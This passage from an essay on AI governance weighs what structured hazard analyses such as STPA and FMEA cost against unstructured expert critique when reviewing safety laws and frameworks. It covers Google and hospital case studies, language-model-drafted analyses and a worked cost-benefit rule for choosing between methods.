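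Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires FMEA, fault trees, STPA or any other named hazard analysis method. A developer could satisfy either with a good hazard analysis or with a well-documented series of expert discussions. This flexibility is probably wise while nobody has shown which method works best on AI governance, but it lets two companies comply with the same rule and give their auditors records that are impossible to compare.

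A particular method could still become normal practice without a new law, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets California and EU requirements. It says its approach draws on standards that include ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO 42001 requires a risk assessment process but leaves the choice of method to the organisation. If a later standard for advanced AI adopted STPA, developers would have to say whether they followed it.

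Two California bills that OpenAI has announced it supports also deal with who should do the checking. SB 813 covers the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors. Those standards could address one of the nuclear regulator's worries, the lack of criteria for competence, if they required auditors to show that they can find a serious omission as well as that they have the right qualifications.

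For now, the auditors hired under the White House accord may start work up to a month before the companies' minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor could end up confirming only that a company follows its own rules. To check more than that, the auditor could ask for a list showing which hazard each rule addresses and which rule addresses each hazard. A company could hand over this list if it had done a hazard analysis, but would otherwise have to start writing it.

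## What does hazard analysis cost, and when is it worth doing?

Published hazard analyses have taken from six to several hundred person-hours. Most of these figures leave out analysts' training time and the time other people spend fixing the problems the analysts find.

### What organisations have spent

Supporters of STPA often point to Google, which uses the method to prevent outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas on Google's first STPA pilot. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

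If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about 800 hours, or 200 hours for each incident it could have prevented. That is little time for a company whose outages can affect billions of people. However, the estimate relies on hindsight, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Nobody reports what the same two engineers would have found in 800 hours of looking for defects however they liked.

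Later analyses at Google seem to have been quicker. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, USENIX, 2024) reports that each took a matter of engineer-weeks and that together they uncovered hundreds of scenarios. It uses a 2021 outage to illustrate the kind of flaw the analyses look for. An automated system relied on too low a figure, so it scheduled a cut to an important service's computing resources. Its designers had added a delay of several weeks to give people time to object, but nobody received notice of the cut. A governance plan with a waiting period before a model's release would have the same flaw if nobody told the regulator that the period had begun.

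Google staff also tried a much smaller STPA on an organisation, which is closer to a governance plan than software is. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, describe an analysis of the team that selects AI training materials for Google's divisions. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, or roughly 50 hours in total. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "not exhaustive". It helped them clarify responsibilities, and they recommended more support from leaders and better status updates. An experienced manager could probably have made both recommendations without STPA.

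FMEA can take even less staff time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes introducing it to the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Teams of three to six people analysed eight processes, such as a new patient record system and the bottles used for breast milk. They listed 59 possible failures in about 100 person-hours, calculated by multiplying each team's size by its meeting time. The total leaves out preparation and the lead researcher's work between meetings.

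Even so, staff had proposed 19 analyses, and the department dropped seven because people lacked the time. In three other cases the person in charge thought an analysis unnecessary, and one unit was interested but found no suitable process. An average of under 13 hours per analysis is not much for a department with about 400 staff, but the difficulty was finding a time when several busy people could meet. Scheduling was also the main problem in the US nuclear regulator's STPA sessions, according to Thomas and colleagues.

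Training can take more time than the analysis. Thomas and colleagues say that the regulator's 11 sessions were no substitute for an 80-hour STPA class, and that a short class isn't enough to produce experts. Sending four analysts to the 80-hour class would take 320 hours of staff time, more than six times what Ram and Holthaus spent on their analysis. If an agency used those analysts on eight plans, the training would come to 40 hours per plan, but a campaign group that wants to examine one bill would do better to hire a facilitator.

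Many people who sign up for training never use the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled up within days of its announcement, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since offered 30- and 60-minute tutorials, partly to find out who is keen enough to attend the workshop.

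### The cost of a long list

Hazard analysis can produce a long list of possible failures, and someone has to read it. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen, 2025) reviewed 18 papers on children's hospital care, whose lists ranged from 20 to 702 possible failures. The team with the longest list rated 37 of its failures as high-risk. At five minutes each, reading all 702 would take one person about 58 hours, mostly on failures the team did not rate as high-risk.

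Acting on the results takes longer. Falzone and Sloss say that Google handled its hundreds of scenarios with a mix of quick fixes and carefully planned engineering, which it fitted into its normal planning. Google could do this because its own engineers control the software. A regulator with a list of 50 gaps in a developer's safety framework has to persuade the developer to close them. If each gap took ten hours of letters and meetings, the regulator would spend 500 hours on them, however quickly it had obtained the list.

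The hours spent on hazard analysis are much better documented than the benefits, because it is hard to tell how often anyone acts on these lists. The Finnish teams devised 52 corrective actions, but the researchers don't report whether the hospital carried them out. The earlier review found that hospitals had not systematically reported improvements either.

Hazard analysis also takes experts away from other work. The people best able to analyse an AI developer's safeguards could instead test its models, investigate its incidents or critique its framework. If few people can do that work, their time is worth more than their hourly wage.

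### What language models change

Language models can now do much of the drafting. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose scenarios for each unsafe control action in their STPA, and a separate instance sort the scenarios into types. They warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage, so they present the results as candidates. Readers may not notice the skew, just as the car mechanics underestimated what was missing from a pruned fault tree.

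Mylius argues that structured methods suit language models because these methods divide the work into small tasks and leave a record that people can check. But a model can also write a free-form critique of a plan in minutes, so using models reduces the work for both approaches.

The thoroughness of an analysis depends heavily on the choice of model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports on STPAs of three hardware systems by models from five vendors, in which thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate test, an analysis tool running on Claude Opus 4.8 examined itself and linked all 156 of its unsafe control actions to a hazard and a requirement. This is weak evidence of a good analysis, because the software created a slot for every combination of action and error type and then derived a requirement from each filled slot. The model marked none of the 156 as inapplicable, whereas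 Mylius decided that one of the four questions made no sense for resetting an AI agent's memory, since a reset has no duration. Of the 156 requirements, 118 cited a reference that the tool had verified, and the other 38 cited nothing.

Comparisons with human experts suggest that models imitate the form of expert work better than its judgement. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by three models with experts' versions. The texts were very similar on an automated measure, but a close reading of the best model-written set found requirements fixed too early, unsupported estimates and too much specification. A model with these faults might write a requirement that a regulator respond within 48 hours when nobody had checked whether the regulator could.

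Models may also rate risks differently from experts. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models consistently gave lower ratings than senior and specialist security professionals across 18 scenario questions. The professionals disagreed widely among themselves (mean rating 3.87, standard deviation 2.41), so it is unclear who was right. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of FMEA research, concludes that models speed up drafting and suggest new failures but score them inconsistently, so people still have to check the output.

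These studies provide little evidence about governance plans, and research on the engineering uses is also at an early stage. *SAFARI* (2026) is a benchmark that uses real industrial hazard analyses to test how well leading models describe and rate hazards. The paper notes that most earlier work consisted of case studies or concerned particular systems.

For now, it seems safest to use a language model after the experts have written their own list, so that its suggestions can't narrow their thinking. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models this way in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, to look for failures in radiotherapy planning that an expert FMEA had not listed.

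Checking the drafts will still take time. The STECA table of a typical AI developer had 21 control relationships. If an STPA produced 36 prompts for each, as it did for the invented plan with the 72-hour notice, a model would draft 756 answers. A person who spent three minutes checking each one would need about 38 hours.

### A rule for deciding

A further analysis is worth doing if it passes two tests. Its expected benefit has to exceed its cost, and it has to exceed what the same hours would achieve if another independent critic spent them on the plan. The expected benefit is a product of three numbers:

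Expected benefit = chance of a useful added finding × chance that someone acts on it × harm avoided if they do

Suppose a regulator has 200 hours to spend on the invented plan, at $150 an hour. All the numbers in this table are invented too:

| | STPA | Another critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a useful added finding | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that someone acts on it | 25% | 40% |
| Harm avoided if they do | $2 million | $2 million |
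| Expected benefit | $150,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The harm figure could represent a 2% chance of a $100 million loss. The critic has a better chance of prompting action because officials are more likely to finish reading a short memo than a long table.

Both options easily pass the first test. The STPA would cover its cost even if the harm avoided were only $400,000. The critic does slightly better on the second test, although the STPA is more likely to find something.

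The harm avoided is the hardest number to estimate, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for both options. Neither does cheaper drafting, if it saves the same amount on each. The result depends mainly on the chance that someone acts on the findings. If that chance rose from 25% to 27% for the STPA, the STPA would be the better choice. A slightly higher chance of a finding would have the same effect, but two competent reviews are unlikely to differ tenfold in what they find. The chance of action can vary that much, from nearly zero for a report that nobody in authority reads to nearly one for a team that can fix its own software.

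This makes Google's experience a poor guide for outsiders. It also means a regulator could make either option more worthwhile by promising to answer every finding in writing. If officials then acted on the same share of findings from each, the STPA would be the better option because it finds more.

The order also matters, because each new critic will repeat some of what earlier critics said. Suppose the next critic has a 20% chance of adding something useful and the one after that has only a 10% chance. The second critic's expected benefit is then $80,000, so the regulator should hire one more critic and do the STPA next. The first critic may find some of what the STPA would have found, but the STPA is still a better choice than a second critic as long as its chance of adding a finding is above 16%.

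The expected harm from false assurance should be subtracted from the STPA's benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that officials, reassured by a finished STPA, drop a safeguard that would have prevented $2 million of harm. The expected loss is $100,000, which would reduce the STPA's benefit to $50,000. That still exceeds its cost but is far below the benefit of the critic's memo, which also carries less of this risk.

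An AI company could replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. Mylius proposes a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with what the company's current methods have found, and record the hours spent. The trial would show how long STPA takes and roughly how often it finds something the current methods missed. To estimate how likely a finding is to lead to action, the company would also have to check after about six months which findings had led to changes.

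### Which plans suit which method

By this rule, structured analysis is the better choice when a plan names its actors and their powers. The analyst can then draw the control structure from the text and spend the time on what could go wrong. If a plan promises only "appropriate oversight", the analyst has to invent most of the structure, and some of the findings will be about those inventions rather than the plan. A critic can point out in one sentence, without a formal analysis, that such a plan names no actors.

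Structured analysis is also more useful when a plan involves many handovers between organisations. Twelve organisations that all deal with one another have 66 relationships between them. A critic who reads the plan from beginning to end will probably not think about all 66, but an analyst can list them in a table.

People are more likely to act on a hazard analysis if they can still change the plan. A rough chart in slides from a Google talk (USENIX, 2025) shows that most software flaws enter at the design stage but are found later, when they cost far more to fix. Thomas and colleagues likewise say that involving engineers and regulators before a design is final reduces rework and the cost of review. Seven of the eight processes that the Finnish teams analysed were new or had recently changed. For AI governance, this suggests giving a draft bill or a safety framework due for revision priority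 over a treaty that dozens of countries have already ratified.

An audit makes a hazard analysis more valuable because the auditor can reuse the record. The company may be able to reuse it too. Mylius expects parts of an STPA to carry over to other threats and products, and expects a control structure to make it easier to see what a change affects. If a first analysis took 200 hours and two updates took 40 hours each, the average for three versions of a framework would be about 93 hours. The saving disappears if a new version reorganises everyone's duties, as happened at NASA.

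Unstructured expert critique suits plans that are vague or whose premises people dispute. A hazard analysis cannot settle disputes such as whether one company should pause alone, or whether a government would enforce a rule against its own country's leading developer. It could also mislead readers, because the analyst's choice of system boundary can favour one side while the finished table looks neutral.

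Disputes about premises can also have higher stakes. If a critic shows that a law doesn't cover the most dangerous systems, extending it to them may prevent far more harm than adding a missing deadline would. But legislators may be less willing to extend the law, so the additional harm prevented has to make up for the lower chance that they act.

### A cheap sequence

Most plans have some disputed premises and some detailed procedures, so it makes sense to use both approaches, starting with expert critique because it is cheaper. Three critics could each spend a day on the plan's premises without seeing one another's notes. They would ask whether the rules cover the right developers, whether anyone has a reason to obey them, and what happens if a competitor doesn't. If the answers are bad enough, the authors should rewrite the plan before the hazard analysis begins.

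The next stage is a short control-structure check. A facilitator and three people who know the plan could spend a day drawing who controls whom and what information each controller has. Holthaus writes that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, but that one with only four immediately showed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed. The facilitator is important because Holthaus found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control structures on their own.

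The full analysis can then concentrate on the parts where failure would be hard to reverse. A developer that misses the deadline for a quarterly summary can send it a week later, but once it has let customers download a dangerous model, no later order will recover every copy. Mylius notes that analysts can narrow an STPA this way by pursuing only the unsafe control actions that could lead to a chosen loss, although they still need a detailed control structure.

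If four of the 21 control relationships in the STECA table involved something hard to reverse, the team would work through 144 prompts instead of 756. At three minutes per prompt, this would take four people about 29 hours of combined time, compared with about 151 for the full set. With 24 hours for the critics and 32 for the control-structure check, the whole sequence would take about 85 hours, plus the time to write out the most serious scenarios in full.

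The team could still choose the wrong four. A small exception to a company's access rules is easy to reverse on the day somebody grants it, but not two years later, once hundreds more have accumulated and staff depend on them. During the control-structure check, the team should therefore estimate how soon anyone would notice misuse of each power, and add the powers whose misuse would take longest to notice to the full analysis.
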